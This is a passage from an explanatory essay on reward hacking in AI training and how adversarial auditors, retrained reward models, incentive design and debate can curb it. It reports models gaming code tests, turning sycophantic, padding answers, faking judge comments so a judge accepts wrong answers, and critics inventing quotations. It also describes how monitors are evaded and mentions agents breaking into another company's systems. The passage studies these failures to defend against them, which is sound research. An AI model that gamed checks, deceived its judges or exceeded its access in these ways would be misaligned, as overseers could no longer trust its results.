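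If the hacker or the auditor gets too far ahead, the other stops learning. So when the hacker isn't fooling the auditor on average, the developers mostly pause the auditor's training. They also train the hacker against a slowly changing average of recent auditors.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^\gamma.$$

Among answers that scored high on the reward model, the auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, answers at those averages would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The multiplication makes sense only for positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward would raise it.

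The table gives the results for one of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Measure | Starting model | No defence | KL penalty | Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
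| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed most of the sycophancy that training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The two right-hand columns both use the hacker's answers, so the drop in test gaming from 32.3% to 18.4% comes from having a separate auditor and not just from better data. The other two base models showed the same pattern.

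However, the auditor stops learning when the second stage begins. Beigi and colleagues argue that it remains effective because an ordinary policy optimizes less strongly for evading it than the hacker did. That held in their runs, but a longer run would give the policy more time to find the fixed auditor's errors.

How well an auditor detects hacks also depends on which ones the hacker practised. An auditor trained on sycophancy was nearly as good at detecting padded answers as one trained on padding. But auditors trained on either problem did little better than chance on code gaming, and those trained on code gaming did little better than chance on the other two. Hacking transferred more easily than detection. Training a hacker only to game code tests also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

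### Retraining the reward model on its own mistakes

A developer can also use an adversary to repair the reward model itself. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a model to find answers that the target reward model $R_1$ likes and a second reward model $R_2$ strongly dislikes. If an answer scores above the starting policy's average on $R_1$, the adversary earns

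$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model receives a reward of 21, while an answer that scores 1 on both receives −9. The reward therefore discourages the adversary from writing answers that both models score highly.

Coste and colleagues use disagreement differently, with ensemble penalties that apply throughout training. Bukharin and colleagues treated a larger reward model's scores as the true measure of quality and correlated them with disagreement between two smaller reward models. The correlation was almost zero (−0.05) for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the adversary's. Disagreement can evidently identify extreme hacks, but penalizing it adds noise while the policy is still behaving normally.

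The adversary succeeded against three of the best reward models of the time. In 79% to 100% of cases, human judges agreed that the adversary's answer was worse than the alternative, which the reward model had scored lower. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the experiment with a known true objective, their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was delaying hacking. The procedure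 took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers were too similar to one another.

If an attack fails after two rounds, that shows resistance to that attack but not necessarily to others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that current adversarial training often fails to generalise across attacks. The method also misses any hack that both reward models score highly. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, it reduced code gaming from 56.9% to 36.4%, while their auditor reduced it to 18.4%. They attribute the gap to biases that the two reward models had learned from the same data. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model itself to guide the search for answers it scores wrongly, so they don't need to know beforehand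 which features people prefer.

### Why a larger penalty can mean fewer audits

An auditor that learns alongside the policy needs its own rewards, which affect how much it audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which can send an answer to a reliable check.

The solver receives $r_A$ unless an audit finds misconduct, in which case it receives $r_M$. Misconduct also brings the solver an extra gain of $\Omega$, such as the approval that a persuasive wrong answer earns. The auditor pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit, earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching misconduct and loses a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ if the answer was fine. Let $g$ be the share of answers that are honest and $a$ the share that the auditor checks. Misconduct pays when

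$$\Omega > a\,(r_A - r_M),$$

and auditing pays when

$$(1-g)\,r_{\text{catch}} - g\,r_{\text{fp}} > r_{\text{audit}}.$$

If the solver were always honest, audits would only cost the auditor money and it would stop. Misconduct would then pay, the solver would resume it, and audits would become worthwhile again. As long as $\Omega$ is positive but smaller than $r_A - r_M$, and a catch is worth more than an audit costs, the only equilibrium has both sides mixing their behaviour:

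$$g^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad a^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Suppose a catch earns the auditor 9, while an audit and a false accusation each reduce its payoff by 1. Then $g^* = 8/10$, so 20% of answers involve misconduct. Suppose also that the solver gains 0.5 from misconduct and receives 1 for any answer unless an audit finds fault with it.

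| Solver's reward when caught | Loss from being caught | Audit rate | Misconduct | Misconduct that no audit catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| −4 | 5 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| −9 | 10 | 5% | 20% | 19% |

When the developer raises the penalty, misconduct stops at first because the audit rate is still 25%. The auditor then catches nothing and loses 2 on every audit, so it audits less. Once the audit rate drops below the new threshold, misconduct becomes worthwhile again. Misconduct eventually returns to its original rate, and more of it goes uncaught because there are fewer audits.

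Researchers who study inspection games have known about this paradox for decades. In 1989 the political scientist George Tsebelis described the underlying mistake in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting the police as fixed, like the chance of rain, because the police adjust to how people drive. Tsebelis (1990) stated his conclusion in the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

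According to Agarwal and colleagues, heavier punishments in laboratory experiments lead inspectors to inspect less, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders respond to punishment more than it predicts. The paradox also requires an inspector who can change the audit rate. If the developer fixes that rate in the training code, Becker's calculation still applies.

Under the formulas, raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 9 to 19 would instead halve misconduct to 10%. But *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) shows that a larger reward can increase misconduct when the inspector moves first and the offender responds.

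Suppose, in a variation on the example, that the auditor commits to an audit rate and also loses 3 from each act of misconduct because it shares some of the harm. With a solver who loses 2 when caught, any rate above 25% stops misconduct, and the auditor loses about 0.5 per answer. At a rate just below 25%, every answer involves misconduct. The auditor then gains about $0.25 \times 8 = 2$ per answer from catches but loses 3 from the harm, for a net loss of 1, so it prefers to deter misconduct. If a catch earns 19, the lower rate brings in about 4.5, for a net gain of 1.5, and the auditor does better by letting misconduct continue. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who lost business when they reported violations, this auditor would lose income if violations stopped.

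### Changing the rewards as the models learn

A developer would ideally have an honest solver and an auditor that rarely needs to act, but that state isn't an equilibrium. Training doesn't reliably settle at the mixed equilibrium either. Because models change gradually, Agarwal and colleagues use a controller that adjusts the rewards during training to try to keep both models close to the desired state.

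The controller needs a measure of success separate from the rewards. Agarwal and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a correct answer that the auditor does not flag, 0.5 to an error that it catches, 0.1 to declining the task, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to an error that it misses. The controller chooses among eight sets of rewards. For example, one set rewards the solver more for declining, and another penalises both models more for missed errors. After the solver and auditor train on one set for a while, the controller measures the resulting value on other tasks. It then favours sets that have recently done well but keeps trying the others.

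In the experiment, both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver could write a program or decline. The auditor then saw the program and could write one test meant to expose a bug, or write none. The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of the solver's responses that were wrong programs. It fell from 0.619 to 0.286 with adaptive rewards. It ended at 0.608 with a fixed binary reward, which gave each model 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and at 0.622 when the solver trained alone.

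A run with one of the eight reward sets held fixed ended at 0.598, and its auditor behaved much as the theory predicts. As the solver improved, the auditor stopped testing, and by round 46 of 80 it stayed silent on 99.7% of programs. Under those rewards, the auditor was penalized 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test, but there was no penalty for silence about a faulty program. The solver earned 0.1 whether it declined a task or made an uncaught error, so once the auditor went silent, the solver had no reason to decline tasks it couldn't do.

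Much of the improvement with adaptive rewards came from declining more often. On 400 programming-contest tasks from LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver's hallucination rate was 0.57, compared with 0.84 for the solver trained on the binary reward. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the adaptive solver to attempt every task, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the original model. It had mostly declined tasks it couldn't solve, since it failed 99% of the ones it would have declined. But it solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained on the binary reward, and did worse than the original model on the developers' own measure of value.

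A solver can also game the hallucination rate by declining to answer. One solver trained alone, with a reward of 0.1 for declining, declined 97.5% of the time and brought its hallucination rate down to 0.01. The adaptive solver avoided that extreme.

Each of these results comes from a single run with one random seed. The baselines don't show how much of the benefit came from changing the rewards. The binary reward gave the solver no credit for declining, and seven of the eight reward sets had no run of their own, so a better fixed set might have closed some of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the adaptive run. Later solvers generally did better, but auditors stopped improving after about round 22, so most of the later gains came from the solver.

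Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to stop an auditor's silence from hiding errors, which they have not yet tested. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share $\rho$ of the rest. When the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward. If the judge is always right and an error reaches it with probability $q$, misconduct stops paying when

$$q\,(r_A - r_M) > \Omega.$$

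With $\rho = 5\%$ and $\Omega = 0.5$, an auditor that never flags anything leaves $q$ at 5%, so the solver's loss from being caught must exceed 10. If the auditor flags 60% of errors, $q$ rises to 62% and a loss of just over 0.8 is enough. The random reviews provide a minimum level of deterrence, but a small $\rho$ requires a large penalty, and GRPO's normalisation would shrink that penalty's effect.

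A developer can also test the auditor by planting errors, which give it something to find even when the solver behaves well. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest.

### Verifiers that remember past hacks

An overseer that learns only from the policy's latest behaviour can forget old hacks, and the policy can then return to them. Keeping a detailed archive of every hack found so far prevents this. It also gives the overseer an advantage that grows during training, because the policy retains only what earlier updates left in its parameters, while the overseer can have both updated parameters and the archive. The policy then has to find a hack that differs from all the recorded ones.

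Beigi and colleagues' auditor has a small memory of this kind. It keeps training on up to 1,000 of the hacker's past answers that it failed to detect, and drops those it has learned to recognise. Reducing the memory to 250 answers raised code gaming from 18.4% to 25.0% and sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7%. Doubling it to 2,000 made almost no difference. The memory seems to help, but these experiments covered only a few kinds of hack, and a policy with more ways to cheat might need a larger archive.

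A developer can also train several verifiers on different histories and choose one at random for each attempt. A hack is then worth repeating only if it works against most of them. This is another ensemble, so the benefit depends on how much the verifiers' errors differ.

### Overseers that are too harsh or share a blind spot

An overseer rewarded for finding faults may start reporting them in good work. A verifier that writes its own software tests could fail a correct program based on an odd reading of the instructions, and the policy might respond by filling its code with unnecessary checks. If the verifier's reading drifts far enough from the ordinary one, no honest solution passes, and the policy can again earn reward only by hacking.

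Beigi and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off. When they doubled the hacker's incentive to evade the auditor, sycophancy in the final policy fell slightly, from 36.4% to 34.9%, but helpfulness fell from 78.6 to 73.9. Raising $\gamma$ too far reduced hacking further but also took reward away from genuine answers.

Penalizing the auditor for false alarms discourages this, but it also discourages useful audits. In the earlier example, raising the penalty for a false accusation from 1 to 5 would raise the equilibrium rate of misconduct from 20% to 43%. A developer could instead require the verifier to justify each test from the task description, or let the policy appeal.

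The opposite failure is harder to see because the scores look good. The verifier may write plausible tests and the policy may pass them all, while the tests and the code both omit part of what the user asked for. In adversarial training for image generators, one network produces pictures and another learns to distinguish them from photographs, so the second network always has real examples to compare against. A verifier for a new programming task has no such collection of correct answers.

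This is more likely when the models share origins, and Agarwal and colleagues started the solver and the auditor from the same model. *No Free Checker* recommends also scoring outputs with a panel of verifiers that were not used to train the policy. Like a monitor kept out of training, the panel can show that the policy has adapted to the verifier it was trained against, but it misses errors that all its members share.

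### Whether a stronger policy outruns its overseer

More capable policies search more widely for ways to score well, and longer tasks give them more actions to try, so people who find and patch hacks by hand are likely to fall behind. Training the overseer helps because growth in computing power and model capability can strengthen both the overseer and the policy.

But the policy has more to learn from than the overseer does. The proxy scores every attempt, and the developer can generate as many attempts as the budget allows. The policy can learn from those scores even when they are wrong. The overseer needs labels showing whether an answer met the true objective, and for difficult cases those labels come from people, who can produce only a small number. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proved that a training record alone can't show which accepted answers are hacks, so more ordinary training data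 can't replace those labels. If this imbalance is decisive, a strong enough policy will eventually find hacks that the overseer hasn't been trained to recognise.

Both adversarial methods above need few labels because they guess which answers are hacks. Bukharin and colleagues rely on disagreement between reward models, and Beigi and colleagues rely on patterns in the activations. The guess has to be reasonably good. When Beigi and colleagues picked the exploitative examples at random, code gaming was 39.6% instead of 18.4%. When they verified the examples with task-specific measures, it was 19.8%, so their guess did at least as well as real labels. However, researchers already knew how to measure these hacks, and the objection is mainly about hacks they don't know how to measure.

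The main reply is that checking work is usually easier than producing it. A policy may need thousands of attempts before it starts editing the test file, but an overseer can detect the edit by comparing two files. A single labelled example may then be enough to catch every later use of the same trick. Small overseers have done fairly well in these experiments. Beigi and colleagues' auditors had 25 to 50 million parameters and monitored policies with 7 or 8 billion, although they also used the activations of a much larger reward model. When Agarwal and colleagues paired the 7-billion-parameter solver with a 3-billion-parameter auditor, the pair scored 0.17, on a scale where an empty answer scores 0.

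Detecting many serious hacks also requires no new labels. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, any competent judge that reviewed their actions could have identified the problem. A developer can therefore keep much gaming from increasing the reward just by penalizing what judges can already recognize, even if a sufficiently strong policy would still find hacks they miss.

The reply is weakest when finding a flaw is as hard as producing the work, as with a long research project that contains one misleading analysis. An overseer with few labels and no easy test has little advantage there unless something makes the flaw easier to find. Debate is meant to do this by rewarding a second model for pointing out the flaw.

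## Debate as adversarial oversight

In debate, a second model earns reward by showing the judge what is wrong with the first model's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge picks the winner. In many later versions, only one model, the proposer, gives an answer, and the other, the critic, argues against it. A hack then earns reward only if the judge accepts it despite the critic's objections.

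*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large code change might go. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function on that input and gets the right value. The critic disputes a single step of the trace, a call to a software library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the code. If the versions differ, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0. If they match, the rewards are reversed.

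Suppose an accepted answer earns a reward of 1, and a judge working alone accepts 80% of hacks. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, and the judge accepts only the successful ones. A hack then earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt 0.4. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of the hacks it would have accepted, the average reward for a hack falls to 0.24, below that for honest work. But if the critic also persuades the judge to reject half the correct solutions, honest work earns only 0.2, and hacking is again the better strategy. Debate therefore discourages gaming only if critics are more persuasive against hacks than against correct solutions.

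Irving and colleagues base debate on a similar claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, two models took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This was an easy case, because the models could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't falsify them.

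### How a short debate can settle a long argument

Suppose the proposer states how many primes are below a billion. Checking every number is impractical, so the proposer also gives the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. The critic points to a half with a wrong count, the proposer splits it again, and after about 30 splits a single number is left. The judge only has to check the sums and whether that number is prime.

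Irving and colleagues prove that debate between ideal players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. A judge who checks a single proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, which researchers widely believe is a smaller class.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to count the primes itself to know which half contains the error. A real critic may not be able to, and a dishonest proposer can exploit this by splitting a false claim into parts that are too hard to check. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

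For example, a proposer might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no efficient method is known for finding its factors. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one claim is false but can only guess which. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, the opposite of what debate needs. The judge could settle this example by running the fast test too, but a dispute over a research plan may have no such shortcut. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem also arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

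### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by requiring the proposer to write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that the honest side can win with little more computation than the argument itself requires, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

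When people disagree about a step, such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw, the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the stated probability. In this version, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to any judgement. If changing every probability by at most $\delta$ can change the probability of the final verdict by at most $K\delta$, the number of judgements needed grows as $K^2$. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol in the 2023 paper takes about 20 million samples of the disputed step, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the number of judgements grows than as a practical procedure.

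The proof also assumes that a careful person who read the whole argument would reach the right conclusion, and that the models can predict human judgements accurately. Researchers don't yet know whether debate still works when people are consistently wrong about some questions. Writing everything down also takes a lot of work, since a coding model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

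### Betting against the opponent's estimates

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 method, again lets the first model, the prover, give only part of the argument. The prover splits its claim into subclaims. The second model, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error.

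In the factoring example, suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the next estimate will be off by about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw that neither side can find.

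Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the prover's expected payoff $V$. An honest prover that can answer all the subclaims is guaranteed

$$V \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on almost every question, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator that holds the average payoff to

$$V \le \frac{\Pr(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. Here $d$ is the number of levels of splitting, $\eta$ is a margin of error, and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing.

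Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Flaws would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 100. Only the honest prover's guarantee depends on this stability. If every way of splitting a true claim is fragile, the protocol rejects the claim, because it can't distinguish that argument from a false one. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

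The guaranteed advantage of honesty can be very small. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, a prover that is always right earns at least $1/256$, or about 0.004, while one that is right half the time earns at most about 0.002 plus $\eta$. Making $\eta$ small enough to separate them takes much more computation, because the amount the estimator needs grows as $1/\eta^2$. That amount also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each split. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead looks for protocols that need only one prover.

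The upper limit on the prover's payoff holds only if the estimator has adapted to the prover's current strategy, and training may not achieve that. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator, both starting from a one-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about long passages. The models settled into degenerate strategies or uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain these failures, but the prover received at most about 20 rounds of updates, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

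### Training a policy against a critic

The best evidence that debate reduces gaming comes from a simpler protocol with one solution and one critique. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared this protocol with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge scores the solution without a critique. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed.

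The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues used those answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

One policy learned both the proposer and critic roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The policy could reason privately before writing in either role, but the critic's visible text was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

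To measure hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = (s - h)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $h$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among all answers, $p$ is the share that are correct and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores about 0. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.63. If the policy then learns to get 25 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, the share of accepted answers rises from 75% to 90%, but the MCC falls to 0.15.

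| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak | Stable for much longer |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levels off | – |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the other two differences more important. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run.

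Without a critic, the policy learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary could type the letters left after lunch. The correct answer is 704, but the policy answered 128 and added that the opponent "can't find flaws", although no opponent was taking part. The judge accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

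These tricks didn't appear when there was a critic, though the policy still took shortcuts. In one debate it had to minimise an algebraic expression and gave an answer of about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic pointed out that the solution required a cubic equation to have three positive roots, when at that point it had only one real root. The judge then ruled against the proposer.

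The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools four debate runs with different settings and three baseline runs, and it includes only one run on the known answers. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so some of the delay in hacking may come from slower training. But the policy seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and its accuracy held up well after that.

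Two alternatives without a critic did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the policy write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn during training was no better than no critic.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic in this game is not penalized for objecting. Unlike the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, it therefore has no reason to go silent, but it also has no reason to accept good work. Kenton and colleagues told most of their critics to be "honest brokers" and confirm correct solutions. The critics often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

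Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic always wins, good and bad solutions both get no reward, so the proposer can't learn which is better. The word limits prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think some critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

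Despite the limits, critics used capital letters and called flaws "irrefutable". Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider a dishonest critic a failure in itself, because developers would deploy only the proposer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. Their view is reasonable as long as sound solutions still win more often than hacks. In similar work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the proposer's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

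A rebuttal can help when the judge is easy to mislead. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Critics then invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. Letting the proposer reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge without a rebuttal.

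Another experiment suggests that part of the critic's difficulty is convincing the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for ways to tell, before any training begins, when a critic will help. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

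In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily run the same test before training. Passing it wouldn't show that the judge will withstand optimisation, because Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than the baseline.

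Prover-verifier games train the judge as well. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and a "faithful translator" turns the solution into a proof that is easy to check. A "sneaky translator" writes convincing proofs of wrong answers, and a verifier learns to tell the two apart. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator preserves the solver's answer and the verifier accepts its correct proofs and rejects false ones. But verifiers in these games learn from the true answers, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes, and debate is meant for tasks where developers don't have those answers.

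### Persuasion and shared mistakes

Human judges are open to persuasion too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) created 68 AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. They did this equally often for the right and wrong sides. Each of 369 people then judged one debate. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

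None of the four types of manipulation had a statistically significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six AI judges. That selection may inflate the effect, but training also selects for whatever sways the judge. If both debaters learn the same tricks, the effects may partly cancel out, but not fully if one side has an advantage, as the critic does when it can read the solution first and tailor its attack.

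Debate, like an ensemble whose members share a bias, does not protect against a mistake that both debaters make. This risk was present in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the same model played both debaters. Using two different models might reduce shared mistakes, but it would double the memory needed for the weights.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and that models which are already misaligned could also easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training before models become misaligned, so that each learns to benefit from exposing the other.

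## Giving the model a legitimate alternative to gaming

Monitors, audits and debate are all meant to reduce the reward for a hack. Increasing the reward for honest work can also satisfy the inequality $G - C < H$. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's lending example, an applicant could earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and the lender had to detect 20% of false reports to make misreporting pointless. If a free course lowered the cost of the credential to 0.4, detecting 10% would be enough. At a cost of 0.2, misreporting would have no advantage even without audits.

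### Spending part of the audit budget on help

Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, asked how a lender should divide a fixed budget $B$ between audits and help with genuine improvement, such as teaching applicants about finance. If the lender spends $b$ on help, applicants pay only a fraction $s(b)$ of the original cost of improving. Let $c$ be that cost, $u$ the value of the loan, $F$ the fine for a detected lie and $n$ the number of applications that clear the threshold. An applicant then prefers improving to lying when

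$$s(b)\,c \le \frac{B-b}{n}\,(u+F).$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss from an audit. To persuade as many people as possible to improve, the lender should choose the $b$ that maximises $(B-b)/s(b)$.

In one of their examples, $s(b) = 1/(b+1)$ and the best choice is $b = (B-1)/2$. A lender with a budget of 9 would spend 4 on help and 5 on audits. This split raises $(B-b)/s(b)$ from 9 to 25, so people whose improvement costs nearly three times as much would choose it over lying. The example is favorable to help, since 4 units remove 80% of the cost of improvement. In general, help is worth funding only if some amount of it lowers that cost by at least as large a share as it takes from the budget.

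If everyone values the loan equally, a lender that cares only about profit chooses the same split as one that wants as many people as possible to improve. Applicants who improve become profitable customers, while successful liars lose the lender money. These two goals can diverge when people value the loan differently. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies lenders that have a reason to withhold help from some applicants.

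A developer can make honest success more likely by supplying the files a task needs or by including easier problems. Wong and colleagues' models hacked less often when they trained on problems they could already solve about half the time. These measures don't help with a task that has no honest solution.

### When failure is the only honest result

On an impossible task, honest attempts earn nothing, so hacking still pays even if a monitor catches 90% of hacks and takes away their reward. Now suppose a hack earns 1, but the model can instead stop and report the problem for a reward of $e$. If the monitor detects a hack with probability $d$ and detection costs the model $L$, hacking earns less than stopping when

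$$dL > 1 - e.$$

With $L = 1$ and $e = 0.6$, the monitor has to catch only 40% of hacks.

The table shows GRPO applied to eight attempts at an impossible task. Two are hacks, and the monitor catches one and reduces its reward to 0.

| What the other six attempts do | Advantage of the uncaught hack | Advantage of the caught hack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, for 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.27 |
| Stop and report, for 0.6 | +1.68 | −2.27 | −0.59 |

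The exit turns the total push towards hacking into a push away from it, but only because the monitor catches one of the two hacks. If the monitor missed both, each hack would have an advantage of +1.73 whether the other six attempts failed or stopped, so an exit can supplement detection but can't replace it.

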